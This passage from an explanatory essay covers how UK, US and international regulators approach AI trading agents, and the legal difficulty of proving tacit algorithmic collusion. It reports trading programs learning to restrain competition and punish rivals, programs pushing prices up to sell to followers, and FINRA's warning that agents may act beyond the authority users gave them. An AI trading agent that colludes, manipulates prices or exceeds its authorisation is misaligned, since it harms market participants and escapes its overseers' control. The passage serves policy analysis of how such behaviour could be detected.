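Regulators were not very worried about AI trading until recently. In October 2025, Hall told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall said herding could become a risk in the future. If the Bank saw something worrying, it would speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

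The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on April 1, 2026. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) repeated that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but warned that the risk could rise quickly. The Bank was already working on simulations to study when trading agents herd.

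By June 30, Breeden's emphasis had changed. In the *Agents of change* speech, Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does, and pointed out that the existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants had raised a similar concern in February, describing their usual methods of checking models as under strain.

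The speed of automated trading supports Breeden's doubt. Knight's server made almost 1,500 trades a second, and a person who takes five seconds to check an order would need about two hours to check that many. Human approval of each order is practical for a retail agent that trades twice a week, though it doesn't prevent crowding.

Breeden also suggested remedies that act on the whole market. One is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Another is to include public goals, such as stability, in an agent's objectives. A firm that did this alone would probably lose money to rivals, because its agent would sometimes hold falling shares while theirs sold. Regulators would therefore need to require it of every firm and have some way to check it.

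Other British regulators have moved in the same direction. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), promised in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that it would give more attention to system-wide risk. The FCA's *Mills Review* argues that as AI goes from recommending actions to taking them, the danger shifts from harm inside one firm to harm across the system. It also advises against rushing to write new rules.

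In November, Hall gave a stronger warning than the year before, saying that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as examples of how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

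These warnings concern what agents could do if firms gave them more freedom, so they don't contradict what Hall said in 2025. According to Business Quarter, the Bank still considers agents' use limited in critical financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of the firms that completed the full version used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey counted firms, not trades, and covered all kinds of financial work, so it gives little indication of how much trading is done by agents.

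Breeden's evidence suggests that trading firms are similarly cautious, mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In 2024, Hall described the practice as using deep learning to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to trade on them. Some Robinhood customers already let agents trade without approval, so retail customers may be ahead of professionals in adopting autonomous trading.

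Guidance in the US and internationally has focused on individual firms, which could follow it fully and still all sell at the same moment. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, advised firms in 2015 on how to test and supervise trading algorithms. In its December 2025 oversight report, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and decide where a person should step in. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, has drawn up 12 practices that cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management.

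### Collusion without intent or communication

Hall's warning about collusion also raises a legal problem. US competition law forbids agreements to restrain trade, so a prosecutor has to show that there was an agreement, usually from the parties' messages or meetings. The law against spoofing also requires intent, which Sarao admitted.

A prosecutor would have no comparable evidence of learned restraint. The programs exchange no messages, and every order they send is genuine. An investigator who opened one of the Q-learning programs would find only a table of estimated values, with nothing in it about a rival. The program's owner might truthfully say that they only instructed it to earn as much as possible.

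EU law comes closer, because it defines market manipulation to include orders that give a misleading signal or hold a price at an artificial level. Regulators also don't always have to prove intent. This definition could cover Dou's planning programs, which push a price above the share's value and then sell to the traders who follow. It fits restraint less well, because traders who hold back affect the price by buying less, and no trader has a duty to buy more.

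Regulators could look for the behaviour itself by repeating Dou, Goldstein and Ji's test in a simulator, forcing one program to trade heavily and watching for punishment by the other. But they would need both firms' programs, in the state the programs reached by trading with each other. The experiments with market-making programs showed that testing each program against a fixed rival would not be enough.

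The test would also miss programs that hold back because of bad luck, since they don't punish anybody. To catch those, a regulator would have to compare the firms' profits with what they would have earned by competing. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they had chosen every asset's value.
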